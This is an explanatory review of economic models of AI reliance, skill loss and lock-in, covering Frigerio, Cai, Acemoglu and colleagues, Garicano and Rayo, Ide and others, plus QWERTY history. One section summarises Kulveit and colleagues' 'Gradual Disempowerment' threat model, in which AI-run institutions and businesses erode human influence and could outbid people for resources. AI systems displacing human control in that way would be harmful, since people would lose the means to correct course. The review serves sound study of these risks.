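| Share using AI | Average skill | Pay by hand | Pay with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 53% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The model has a tipping point when 53% of people use AI. Below that share, working by hand has the higher payoff, so people copy the hand workers and AI use dies out. Above it, AI use spreads to everyone, and each person ends up with a payoff of 0.35, compared with 1 if they had all kept working by hand.

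Whether a tipping point exists depends on two opposing effects. As AI use goes from nobody to everybody, skill loss lowers the pay for hand work by 1 − r, and crowding lowers the pay for AI work by c. AI use reinforces itself only if the first fall is larger. Random switching blurs the difference between the two outcomes, so the exact condition for two stable states is:

(1 − r) − c > 8m

where m is the rate of random switching. In the example the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.016. Skill loss is therefore not enough for lock-in. If crowding were stronger than skill loss, each new AI user would make AI less attractive to the next, and the population would settle at a stable mixture of both methods.

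Now suppose b rises slowly from a low level as AI improves. Few people use AI until b reaches about 0.93, when the share of people using it jumps from about 5% to almost 100%. If b then falls, people keep using AI until b is down to about 0.33. This is hysteresis, as at Ruth's firm, but with a much wider gap between the two thresholds.

These jumps between almost nobody and almost everybody come partly from the assumption that each new AI user adds the same amount of crowding. If crowding becomes serious only when AI use is widespread, the population can tip from hand work to partial adoption. If crowding is severe at first and then levels off, the population can tip from partial to near-complete adoption.

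The lock-in also depends on people choosing a method by what it pays now, when nobody in the all-AI population is earning well by hand. If one copywriter went back to hand work, she would earn nothing at first, but skill in this model recovers as fast as it fades. If half of an unpractised skill disappears in eight weeks, her pay would pass 0.35 after about five weeks and 0.9 after about six months. Anyone who understood this and could afford a few weeks of low pay would switch back.

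Frigerio and colleagues also describe a related model from *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026). In this model, AI use spreads by social contact and changes people's ability to think unaided, which can again produce tipping points and lasting dependence.

### Why weaker lock-in can mean a more divided workforce

The thresholds of 0.93 and 0.33 come from a simplified version that gives every hand worker the population's average skill. In reality, people who still work by hand are more skilled than average because they have been practising. Their pay therefore holds up even when most others use AI, which weakens the loop.

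The size of the correction depends on the ratio, ρ, of two times:

ρ = 0.69 × (persistence of a person's method) / (half-life of an unpractised skill)

Persistence is how long a person's present method helps predict her later method. If half the population uses AI, people stay with one method for an average of twice the persistence before switching. The gap in skill between hand workers and AI users is (1 − r) × ρ/(1 + ρ), and the effect of skill loss on the choice of method shrinks from 1 − r to (1 − r)/(1 + ρ).

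With a half-life of eight weeks, a persistence of one week and one of six months give very different results:

| | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.09 | 2.25 |
| Skill gap between hand workers and AI users | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Skill effect minus crowding | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| AI benefit at which both outcomes are stable | 0.40 to 0.93 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

The last row treats ρ as constant while AI use changes. In simulations with ρ at about 1, Frigerio and colleagues found that adoption jumped when the benefit rose to about 0.96 and fell back only when it dropped to about 0.79. Lock-in disappears when ρ reaches 2.76, which means a persistence of about 32 weeks if the half-life is eight weeks. As with the copywriter who goes back alone, people who stay with hand work for months recover their skill and earn well, which gives others a reason to copy them, whereas people who try it for a week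 give up before they improve.

But long spells also make people's skills diverge. Suppose half the copywriters use AI, so that average skill is 0.5. With a persistence of one week, everybody has recently worked both with and without AI, and more than nine in ten have a skill between 0.25 and 0.75. With a persistence of six months, about two thirds have a skill either below 0.1 or above 0.9. The two cases would look the same in a survey that reported only AI use and average skill. Both skill distributions come from Frigerio and colleagues' formula, which is approximate because it assumes that skilled people are as likely to switch as unskilled ones.

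The trade-off is less sharp within a single market than it seems, because a workforce can be deeply divided only if both methods are common, and strong lock-in means that nearly everyone uses the same one. To illustrate polarisation, Frigerio and colleagues raised crowding to 1.2, so that 40% of people used AI. With crowding that high, lock-in is impossible at any level of persistence.

In the model, making AI output more varied can also make AI use harder to reverse, because it reduces crowding, the only effect that discourages people from using AI as it spreads. When ρ is 1, cutting c from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the benefit at which people adopt AI only from 0.96 to 0.95, but lowers the benefit at which they give it up from 0.79 to 0.65.

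In one respect, the copying rule probably understates lock-in. An AI user who looks at a well-paid hand worker expects to earn the same, even though she lacks the skill. If people judged by what they themselves would earn next week, going back to hand work would look worse to AI users, and fewer would try it.

### When AI learns from its users

Frigerio and colleagues hold the AI's quality fixed, whereas *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models it as depending on what users do, because AI systems learn from records of human work.

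Each worker can be thought of as a buyer for a clothing chain who has to estimate next season's demand. Demand drifts, so old knowledge becomes less accurate. Cai measures expertise as precision, which is 1 divided by the expected squared error of the estimate, so an expertise of 10 means an expected squared error of 0.1. A buyer who studies the market herself adds a few units of precision. AI adds many more, because it draws on the recorded choices of all buyers.

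In Cai's calibration, the shared data are worth 20 to 50 units of precision, a buyer's own investigation is worth 1 to 5, and the AI costs 0.007 for a fully delegated task. Suppose the AI adds 30 units and the buyer's own investigation adds 3. A buyer with an expertise of 10 then has a total precision of 13 by hand, which gives an error cost of 1/13, or 0.077. With AI, her precision is 40, and her total cost is 1/40 plus the price, or 0.032. For a buyer with an expertise of 25, the total cost is 0.036 by hand and 0.025 with AI. AI saves the less expert buyer about four times as much, so she delegates more.

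Those 30 units improve today's estimate without making the buyer more expert. In Cai's learning rule, workers learn from delegated work a fixed fraction of what they would learn by doing it themselves. As in Caosun and Aral's model, a threshold can therefore separate future experts from workers who gradually become fully dependent on AI. Cai proves that such a threshold can exist when workers care only about the present, and the calibrated version also has one, although its workers look ahead. In Caosun and Aral's illustrated case, a decision-maker with reasonable foresight would have escaped this decline. Cai's workers may not, because someone far enough below the threshold would leave the workforce before relearning had produced a net benefit.

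The buyers' choices also become data that the AI learns from. A buyer who chooses without the AI adds her own reading of the market, while one who delegates mostly repeats what the data already contained. The next season, the AI then has less to learn from. Each buyer's effect on the data is too small for her to notice, so together they use more AI than is good for them. Cai compares this to a model of financial markets by Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in which prices are informative only if enough traders pay to gather their own information.

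Cai calibrated the model to pre-AI data on how wages grow over a career and how fast workers leave the workforce, and to early evidence on who uses AI and how much they learn with it. He first assumed that new workers' skills are spread evenly over the pre-AI range, then that all new workers start at the bottom of that range, which he considers natural for recent graduates. In both cases, the distribution of skill has two peaks, one of experts and one of low-skilled workers who depend fully on AI. The two groups are roughly equal in size when entry skills are mixed, but the low-skilled group is larger when everyone starts at the bottom.

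He then compared this outcome with the choices of an imaginary planner who sets every worker's AI use and takes the effect on the data into account:

| | Mixed entry skills | Everyone enters at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of work delegated | 0.73, cut to 0.40 | 0.88, cut to 0.39 |
| Average skill | 20.3, raised to 23.8 | 16.8, raised to 21.7 |
| Data quality | up 27% | up 51% |
| Long-run gain in welfare per period | 5.9% | 12.3% |
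| Long-run gain over a lifetime | 7.2% | 11.8% |
| Gain with the transition counted | about 1.5% | about 0.3% |

The last row matters most for reversing delegation. The long-run figures compare two settled economies, one of which has always had good policy. An economy already in the trap has to move from one to the other, and output drops while people relearn their jobs. When everyone enters at the bottom, the long-run gain is largest, but losses during the transition cancel nearly all of it, and the economy would have lost much less by staying out of the trap. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this comes close to second-degree path dependence, where people regret the path but would gain little or nothing by changing it now.

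Even the planner leaves a group of low-skilled workers fully dependent on AI, because their work would add little to the data and they would take too long to relearn. The planner concentrates on workers in the middle of the skill range, who can still become experts. Correcting the market failure therefore shrinks the low-skilled group but does not eliminate it.

Better technology does not help much either. When Cai made the AI twenty times more efficient at processing data, delegation in the market rose from 0.88 to 0.99. The planner would also delegate more, but only up to 0.61. The long-run gain from the planner's policy grew from 12.3% to 36.6%, as the AI in the market was processing records that contained little new information.

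The data argument assumes that AI needs fresh human work to learn from. Cai accepts that this is not true in games, formal mathematics and protein-structure prediction, where a system can check its own answers and generate its own training data. Matching bank statements to a ledger is closer to those tasks than to a legal or clinical judgment, whose quality may become clear only years later. As developers learn to check more kinds of work automatically, the data argument covers less of the economy. The argument about individual skill would still apply. Cai also tested a version of the model in which moderate AI use speeds up learning, and the two peaks remained as long as full delegation still slowed it.

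### When a profession stops adding to its knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) took the opposite approach to Cai, keeping the AI's accuracy fixed and letting the stock of human knowledge change.

In the paper's medical example, a doctor needs general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about the patient. General knowledge can be somewhat useful alone, but facts about the patient are useless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. Studying a case teaches her about both, and what she learns about the disease adds a little to the profession's general knowledge, which later doctors can use. She studies only for the patient's sake, because her own addition to general knowledge is too small to affect her. AI gives her information about the patient directly, so she studies less.

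The payoff to a doctor is:

payoff = P(disease) × [g + k × P(patient)] − cost of effort

P(disease) and P(patient) are her chances of judging the disease and the patient correctly, g is the value of general knowledge alone, and k is the extra value of having knowledge of the patient as well. Because the two chances are multiplied, more general knowledge makes studying the patient more worthwhile. AI raises P(patient) without any effort from her, and her own effort then raises it less.

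General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and treatments appear. If X is its precision, the stock passed to the next group of doctors is given by:

1/(next X) = Σ² + 1/(X + new knowledge from everyone's effort)

where Σ² measures how much the subject changes each period. If X is zero, studying a patient is pointless, so nobody studies and X stays at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this state knowledge collapse.

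The state matters only if a profession can slide into it. Suppose knowledge is already scarce and then halves. When X is small, the precision lost to change each period is about Σ² × X², so the effort needed to keep knowledge steady falls to a quarter. The reward for effort falls too, but only to 71%, because P(disease) is proportional to the square root of X at low levels. What happens next depends on how strongly effort responds to reward:

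- If a 1% fall in reward cuts effort by 2%, effort falls to about half. This is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers.
- If it cuts effort by 6%, effort falls to about an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

The threshold is an elasticity of 4. Above it, a profession that starts with little knowledge loses what it has, while one that starts with enough may keep a high level indefinitely.

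More accurate AI lowers effort at every level of knowledge. This reduces the high steady state and raises the tipping point until the two meet and disappear. The table shows this for one set of invented values, with an elasticity of 10:

| AI | P(patient) without study | P(disease) in the high steady state | P(disease) at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 83% | 57% |
| Weak | 69% | 78% | 65% |
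| Slightly better | 71% | no such state | no such point |

In the last row, an AI that raises a doctor's chance of judging the patient correctly without studying from 68% to 71% eventually destroys all medical knowledge. This result depends more on the elasticity than on the AI. Even with an elasticity of 4, a doctor would study a third less if the reward for studying fell by a tenth. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the real elasticity, and they note that rules such as minimum years of medical training would lower it.

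Below 4, a profession with any knowledge always reaches the high steady state, whatever its early choices. More accurate AI still lowers that state. As accuracy increases, the doctors' long-run payoff may rise at first because they make better decisions about patients, but beyond some level of accuracy it falls because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. Delegation can therefore do harm without path dependence, as in Caosun and Aral's steady-state loss.

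Sharing knowledge more widely has the opposite effect to making AI more accurate. If more doctors pool what they learn, knowledge rises and the tipping point falls. But the AI accuracy that a community can survive grows only with the logarithm of its size, so larger communities gain limited protection.

### Suppressing AI, then capping it

For the case with a tipping point, Acemoglu and colleagues derived a two-phase policy. A regulator first suppresses the AI's recommendations completely, so that people have to study and knowledge recovers. Once knowledge has passed the tipping point, the regulator allows AI again but caps its accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run payoff, adding random noise to its recommendations if necessary.

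Suppose doctors in the table's example are using the weak AI and P(disease) has fallen to 60%. This is below the tipping point of 65%, so knowledge is heading for zero. Without AI the tipping point is 57%, so suppression would rescue it. If P(disease) had already fallen to 55%, even a permanent ban would fail, and the profession would need some other source of knowledge, much as Battu's team needed apprenticeships. (With the table's values, the best permanent cap is no AI at all. At an elasticity as high as 10, even the weak AI lowers the long-run payoff.)

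This policy looks better than it should because Acemoglu and colleagues judge it by its average payoff over an endless future, which leaves out losses during a suppression phase of any finite length. Cai's results suggest that such losses can cancel most of a policy's benefit, since counting the transition reduced his largest gain from about 12% to 0.3%.

### Long careers and other reasons to learn

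Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each group of doctors works for a single period and leaves the next group only the public record. Real careers overlap. A doctor who expects to practise for thirty years has a selfish reason to learn how a disease works, because she will meet it again, and the model leaves this motive out. Senior doctors can also pass on knowledge from memory, even when juniors have stopped adding to the record. This motive and the knowledge passed on by senior doctors would both slow a collapse.

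Long careers don't remove the danger, however. The workers in Cai's model have long careers, and some still become dependent on AI. A long career gives people more time to benefit from learning, but they can also lose a skill over that time.

The assumption that everyone has the same motive probably weakens the result more. In the model, people learn only to do better on the case in front of them, but some doctors are curious, some want a reputation, and universities pay others to do research. If a small group keeps studying however little the rest of the profession knows, it adds a constant amount of new knowledge each period, so the stock can never fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues analysed the same change to the equation, but used it to represent AI that generates useful knowledge by itself. With this change, the collapse state becomes a state of low but positive knowledge. A tipping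 point can still separate this low state from a high one if the constant addition is small, so varied motives are a stronger argument against total collapse than against lock-in.

Another weakness of the model is that the AI keeps giving excellent advice about patients even as medical knowledge disappears. If the AI's accuracy depended on what doctors know, it would fall as their knowledge shrank, and doctors would have more reason to study again. Acemoglu and colleagues did let more capable AI also improve the pooling of human knowledge, and found that very accurate AI still drives general knowledge towards zero unless pooling improves fast enough.

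### What each model needs for lock-in

| Model | What gets stuck | What lock-in needs | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues | A population's choice of method | Skill loss outweighs crowding, and people copy whoever earns more now | AI use that preserves enough skill, stronger crowding, or longer spells of hand work |
| Cai | Workers below a skill threshold | Full delegation slows learning, and careers are too short to catch up | AI use that teaches as much as practice; correcting the damage to the data only shrinks the group |
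| Acemoglu and colleagues | A community's general knowledge | General knowledge is essential, effort is very elastic, and people learn only for the case at hand | A required minimum of learning, which makes effort less elastic; a steady outside source of knowledge removes total collapse |

Keeping people in practice while they use AI helps in all three models, though it may take a lot of practice. In Frigerio and colleagues' main example, when people switch methods often, lock-in disappears only if long-term AI users keep at least 73% of full skill. The threshold is 47% when ρ is 1. More original AI output would add new information to Cai's data and to Acemoglu and colleagues' stock of knowledge, but it would strengthen lock-in among the copywriters by reducing crowding.

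The models also differ on whether a person who understood the situation could escape it alone. A copywriter could, by accepting a few weeks of low pay. One of Cai's low-skilled workers could relearn her job but would be right not to, because too little of her career remains for her to benefit. A doctor in a collapsing profession cannot noticeably change what the profession knows, however hard she studies, so only joint action would help her.

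## Theories of firms, training and public institutions

A doctor cannot preserve her profession's knowledge alone, so its survival also depends on organisations. Hospitals decide how many juniors to train, software companies decide what kind of user to design for, and governments decide how much to spend on medical schools. If these decisions depend on how much skill people already have, organisations can complete the loop even when no individual grows more reliant on a tool. Economists described two loops of this kind in the 1990s.

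### When training and innovation wait for each other

*The low-skill, low-quality trap* (Redding, 1996) models an economy in which workers decide whether to train and firms decide whether to invest in research and development. The two investments are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is present. Skilled workers earn little extra at a firm that makes only simple products, and a firm gains little from designing an advanced product if nobody can make it.

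Suppose an accountant can learn to investigate irregular accounts, and a software firm can develop an analysis tool that pays off fully only with a trained user. Each investment costs 3. If both sides invest, each gains 5 before costs, and if only one does, each gains 1. The accountant's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Firm develops the tool | Firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant trains | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
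| Accountant does not | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

The accountant is better off training if she expects the firm to invest in the tool (a payoff of 2 rather than 1), and better off not training if she doesn't (0 rather than −2). The firm's choice depends in the same way on whether it expects her to train. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both invest and one in which neither does, although both sides prefer the first.

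The trap exists only if each investment costs between 1 and 4. Below 1, each side would invest whatever the other did, and above 4 neither would invest even if the other did. Redding likewise found that an economy could have several equilibria only at intermediate values. In the example, a temporary subsidy is enough to escape the trap. If the state pays 2.5 of the accountant's costs, she trains whatever the firm does, the firm then develops the tool, and the state can end the subsidy.

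Redding wanted to explain why some economies combine poorly trained workers with low-quality products. He did not study automation, but the same trap could make delegation hard to reverse. If people stop training as accountants because software does the work, firms have less reason to develop anything for trained accountants, and the next cohort has less reason to train.

### Designing for the skills that people have

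A software firm can usually also build a tool for people without the skill. In *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, Acemoglu (1998) modelled inventors who choose between the two kinds of technology and favour the one with the larger market. Suppose each tool costs £5 million to develop and earns £100 per user. With 60,000 expert accountants and 40,000 non-experts, only the tool for experts makes a profit. If 20,000 experts retire and non-experts replace them, only the tool for non-experts does. That tool makes non-experts more productive, so people have less reason to become experts.

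Acemoglu used this mechanism, called directed technical change, to explain pay in the United States. The number of college graduates rose quickly in the 1970s. This would have reduced graduates' extra pay at first, but it also encouraged companies to develop technology that suited graduates, which could have raised their extra pay above its original level. Delegation could reverse this process. Acemoglu's later paper *Directed Technical Change* applies the same framework to the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when new technologies favoured unskilled workers.

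The effect depends on how easily employers can replace skilled work with unskilled work. If this is hard, a shortage of experts makes their work expensive, and a tool that helps the few who remain is valuable despite its small market. The loop is therefore strongest in jobs where non-experts with software are already a reasonable substitute for experts.

### What a junior pays for her training

In accounting, law and medicine, people learn much of the job from senior colleagues whose time is expensive. Employers are reluctant to pay for this training because workers can take their new skills elsewhere, as David noted of typists. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes the usual solution, in which juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts,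 but AI that can do this work threatens that income.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, worked out when this bargain survives. Because a trainee can leave at any time, the expert passes on knowledge gradually, so that staying to learn the rest is always worth at least as much as leaving. Garicano and Rayo proved that training remains at least as profitable as before AI if the expertise leverage ratio is above *e*, about 2.72. In the paper's original version, this ratio compares the value of a graduate who uses AI with what the AI produces alone. In the revised version, it compares a fully trained graduate's output with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI.

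A simplified calculation with the second definition shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a graduate produces £100,000 a year indefinitely, trainees are unpaid, and everyone discounts the future at 10% a year. To keep a trainee from leaving, the firm has to teach her enough to raise what she could earn elsewhere by 10% a year. Teaching her less at the start lets the firm keep her longer but lowers her annual output. The most profitable plan is to teach her enough at the start to produce about £37,000 a year, which is £100,000 divided by *e*, and to teach her the rest over ten years. Her work during training is then worth £368,000 to the firm in present value.

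Now suppose AI can do, at almost no cost, everything that a person producing £30,000 a year can do. The firm's profit does not change, because its trainees start above that level. If the AI can match a person producing £60,000, the firm has to bring a trainee up to at least that level before she is of any use. She then stays for only about five years to learn the rest, and her work is worth £306,000. If the AI can match a person producing £90,000, she stays for about a year and her work is worth £95,000. A firm that spends £150,000 supervising each trainee would then stop taking them.

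Training can continue even when the ratio is below *e*. With the AI at £60,000 in this simplified version, the bargain is worth as much as before if AI also raises a graduate's output to £111,000, although the ratio is then only 1.85. AI therefore harms training most when it replaces beginners without making experts much more productive.

Garicano and Rayo's theory covers one expert and one trainee, and does not by itself imply lock-in. A profession could become locked in if firms stopped training for so long that the people able to teach had retired. This seems plausible, for the same reason that Battu thought organisations might struggle to rebuild lost capacity, but Garicano and Rayo did not prove it.

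### The same number of juniors with worse teachers

Training can deteriorate even if every junior finds a job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, modelled how people acquire tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. In his model, everyone is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled. Skill in the economy grows because the best experts train several novices each and the worst train none.

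In Ide's illustration, each expert who is in business needs 1.7 novices. With 100 experts and 100 novices, the best 59 experts therefore train all the novices. Then new software takes over some of the novices' tasks, so each expert needs only 1.2. The same 59 experts now train only about 71 novices. The other 29 go to the next 24 experts, who would previously have trained nobody. All 100 novices still have jobs, but 29 of them learn from weaker experts and later become weaker teachers.

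This slows growth permanently, because in the long run output grows each period by a factor of:

growth factor = (novices per expert)^θ

where θ measures how far the best experts stand above the rest. Ide sets θ at 0.5, so the growth factor falls from 1.30 to 1.10. His discount factor implies periods of about ten years. With machines twice as productive as novices, output compared with an economy that did not adopt the new software is:

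| Years after adoption | Difference in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 10 | +41% |
| 20 | +19% |
| 30 | about 0 |
| 40 | −16% |

The best experts automate even though their novices would gain more from keeping the old jobs than the experts gain from automating. The novices could pay to keep the jobs, but they have no savings and can't borrow against the tacit knowledge they would gain, because lenders can't seize it if a borrower defaults. They can offer only their labour, and once they are working for nothing they can't offer more. In practice, this could mean very long hours for low pay, as in investment banking. An expert whose novices already accept such terms earns nothing extra from the future value of her teaching, so she ignores it when deciding whether to automate.

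In the example, the discounted income of all generations falls by about 17% if machines are free, and by more if they are not. This result depends heavily on the discount rate, which Ide sets at about 4% a year. If machines were free, the early gains would outweigh the later losses at rates above roughly 5%.

This model has no reliance effect. The most skilled experts gain most from the machines, so a fall in skill gives nobody a reason to automate more, and there is only one equilibrium. Even so, if experts gave up the new software after thirty years, output would return to its old growth rate but stay 41% below the level it would have reached without the software, because the economy would never make up for the slower learning in those years.

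Permanent growth in the model requires a practically unlimited supply of better methods for novices to learn. If very skilled experts are too rare, growth fades to zero with or without automation. The harm from automation could reverse if software saved experts enough time to take on more projects. In the example, the best experts would have to run 42% more projects to train as many novices as before. Ide shows that they cannot do so if the time needed to supervise people and machines simply adds up, but might if supervision time combines more flexibly and the machines are much better than novices. Automating work that teaches novices nothing does no harm. Ide thinks that early data on junior hiring fit the harmful case better, although the data don't show which experts the displaced juniors went on to work for.

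Automation can lower long-run output without being a mistake. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which automating junior tasks moves earnings to later in life. Suppose a career pays £30,000 a year at first and £60,000 later, and a young person values later pay at half its amount. The career is worth £60,000 to her. If automation changes the pay to £20,000 and £70,000, it is worth £55,000, and she may choose another career worth £58,000. The supply of experienced workers then falls, which in the model lowers long-run output if the automation saves little money.

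Asriyan and colleagues also found that the transition is Pareto efficient, meaning that no policy could make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off. A government that preserved the supply of experienced workers in their model would therefore leave somebody worse off. This is consistent with Ide, who adds up the income of all generations and so allows one generation's gain to offset another's loss.

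### When scarce skill leads to more automation

Wages can produce the reliance effect that is missing from Ide's model. When skilled workers are scarce, their wages are high, so employers automate more of those workers' tasks. Workers then have fewer tasks to learn from, and skill becomes scarcer. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. Employers in the model ignore the effect of automation on learning, because workers can take what they learn to any other firm in the industry.

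In a simple version, the set of tasks is fixed, workers' skill grows faster the more tasks people still do, and beginners with a skill of 1 replace workers who leave. Suppose that, without automation, a worker's skill grows at 90% of the rate at which people leave. In the long run, average skill is then:

average skill = 1 / (1 − 0.9 × share of tasks done by people)

The table compares this with the skill that employers want to hire, for one set of invented values:

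| Share of tasks done by people | Average skill that practice sustains | Average skill employers want |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 84% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 5.3 |

When people do 60% of tasks, employers want more skill than practice sustains. Wages rise, firms automate more, and people's share of tasks falls to 40%. When people do only 20%, the opposite happens, and their share rises to 40%. Above a tipping point of 84%, wages fall and people eventually do every task.

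Lock-in appears when the price of the technology changes. On a scale where the present price is 100, an industry that has never automated stays that way until the price falls below 73, and then the share of tasks done by people drops to about 18%. If the price returns to 100, the share recovers only to 40%. The price would have to rise above 109 before people took back all the work.

In the full model, firms can also create tasks. Cheaper technology lowers the cost of maintaining a wide range of tasks, and people learn from the new ones. While technology is expensive, this effect outweighs automation, so a fall in the price of technology raises skill. Once technology is very cheap, automation dominates, and eventually people do no tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues presented these results in slides in the summer of 2026. The abstract of their May paper instead emphasizes that cheaper technology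 helps an economy with a high rate of learning but pushes one with a low rate into a trap.

In the slides, a planner who took learning into account would automate less and create more tasks than the market does when technology prices are intermediate. The planner could sometimes keep an economy in the high-learning state when the market would let it collapse. But if technology were cheap enough, even the planner would let workers' learning end, so a lasting loss of learning is not always a mistake. The May paper proposes correcting the market with a tax on automation profits and a subsidy, at the same rate, for maintaining new tasks.

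### Institutions that no longer need people

All these models concern people's value as workers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) considered how losing that value could affect the rest of society. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, buy things and go on strike, and partly because the institutions need human labour and thought to function. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people will lose influence even if nobody intends this.

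Suppose, for example, that £10 billion spent on public schools eventually brings the state £15 billion in taxes on wages. A government that cared only about revenue would still pay for the schools. If AI did most of the work and the return fell to £3 billion, the schools would depend on voters who valued education for other reasons. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about armies and police forces, whose human members can refuse orders. They extend it to culture, because beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep such a belief alive.

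Their argument has six steps, which have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well | General observation, with many exceptions |
| They do so partly because they need people's work | History of taxation, schooling and military service |
| As they need people less, people will have less influence over them | Inference from the previous claim, and a comparison with oil-rich states |
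| AI will follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Plausibility |
| Problems in one system will spread to the others | Historical examples, such as tobacco companies' influence on policy and culture |
| People could lose control of their resources and future, and might not survive | Plausibility, if the earlier claims hold |

Kulveit and colleagues do not derive any of these claims from a formal model, but they include a graph, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If wages follow this path, rising wages would not show that people's position was secure.

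The idea closest to the training models is "anticipatory disinvestment". People who expect AI to take over a task stop learning it, and firms stop teaching it, before the AI is good enough to do it. The resulting shortage of skill makes automation more necessary. In Redding's trap, such expectations can be self-fulfilling, but only for some costs and benefits. If a skill pays well enough whatever others do, people will go on learning it.

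In the wider argument, people can lose power even if they keep their skills. Ruth could keep all her ability and still lose her bargaining power because software did the work more cheaply. Retraining would help her firm if the software failed, but it would not restore her influence over an employer or a government that no longer needed her work. Kulveit and colleagues consider this lock-in through lost power effectively irreversible because people would no longer have the means to change course.

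This argument has two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot get necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The step from the first outcome to the second is the most speculative part of the argument.

### Owners, voters and new work

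One objection is that people would still own companies and elect governments. Shareholders could dismiss managers who neglected their interests, and voters could tax AI profits to fund schools. Retired people already have political influence without working.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership and votes are less secure than they look. On ownership, they cite Millidge (2025), who argues that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. On voting, they argue that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. If people lived mainly on government payments, the government would have power over them, and they would lose the influence that their taxes and labour had given them. Their main evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its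 citizens.

This reply shows that influence could weaken, but not that it has to disappear. The aristocracy lost influence to other people who were useful to the state. The evidence from oil is mixed, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people are an imperfect comparison because they live in societies where governments still depend on everyone else's work. No country has yet run without needing its people's labour, so there is no direct historical evidence of whether their influence would last.

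Competition might also protect skill. A bank whose staff could work without AI would have an advantage during an outage, and experienced staff might notice mistakes that a rival missed. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode skill instead, because firms that insist on human oversight will be slower and more expensive. Either could be right, depending on how often the AI fails and how much skilled people add to its work. For Ruth's firm, practising by hand was worth the cost only if a price rise was very likely. In a hospital, where a failure could kill patients, practice would be worth the cost even if failure were much less likely. But competition would reward the hospital only if patients or insurers could tell that its staff had kept their skills.

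The strongest objection is probably that automation can create new kinds of work. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but created work for junior analysts, such as cleaning data and checking complicated formulas. In Ide's model, technology that creates such tasks speeds up learning, because the best experts hire more novices. In his example, the growth factor rises from 1.30 to 1.48 per period.

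That result depends on people being much better than machines at the new tasks. In Ide's example, novices are twice as productive as the machines. If they were only equally productive, not all experts would keep using the new technology. Kulveit and colleagues think that people may lose this advantage. Earlier machines did narrow jobs such as weaving or arithmetic, which left people free to move to more complex work. But AI may eventually do that work too, in which case it could take over new tasks as soon as they appeared.

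This disagreement is therefore mostly about how capable AI will become. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI stopped improving while people remained better at some important work, institutions would still have a practical reason to train them. The mechanisms in the models of training could do harm even then, since none of them requires AI that outperforms people at everything.

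Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary. The more a limit costs a firm, the more the firm gains by evading it, and a country that adopts strict limits may fall behind one that does not.

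## Historical cases in which skills and equipment locked in a technology

Long before AI, people arranged their training, machines and towns around other technologies, sometimes for more than a century. Economists have argued most about the QWERTY keyboard, because typists had already trained on it when an inventor offered a layout he claimed was better.

### How typists came to learn QWERTY

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied to patent a typewriter in 1867. Each key swung a metal bar up to print a letter on the underside of the paper. Neighbouring bars tended to jam if the typist struck their keys in quick succession. She could not see the printing point, so after a jam she might type a row of identical letters before she noticed. Sholes started with an alphabetical keyboard, but by late 1872 he and his financial backer, James Densmore, had rearranged it into something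 close to QWERTY. Remington, an arms maker, took over manufacturing in 1873.

Sholes does not appear to have wanted to slow typists down, though journalists often write that he did. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) found the claim in both The Independent and Fortune. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) went through about six hundred of the inventors' letters and business papers and found that the inventors were very concerned about speed. Galbraith and Kay argue that Sholes solved the jamming problem by putting letters that rarely occur together on neighbouring bars. A QWERTY typist copying the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would strike two neighbouring bars in succession only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times on the same machine with the Dvorak layout, which August Dvorak and a colleague patented in the 1930s.

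Changing keyboard layouts was easy in 1872. Densmore typed a letter to his stepson on the new keyboard and complained that he had to unlearn as well as learn. It was only the second letter he had tried to type on it, and by the end he was getting used to the keys.

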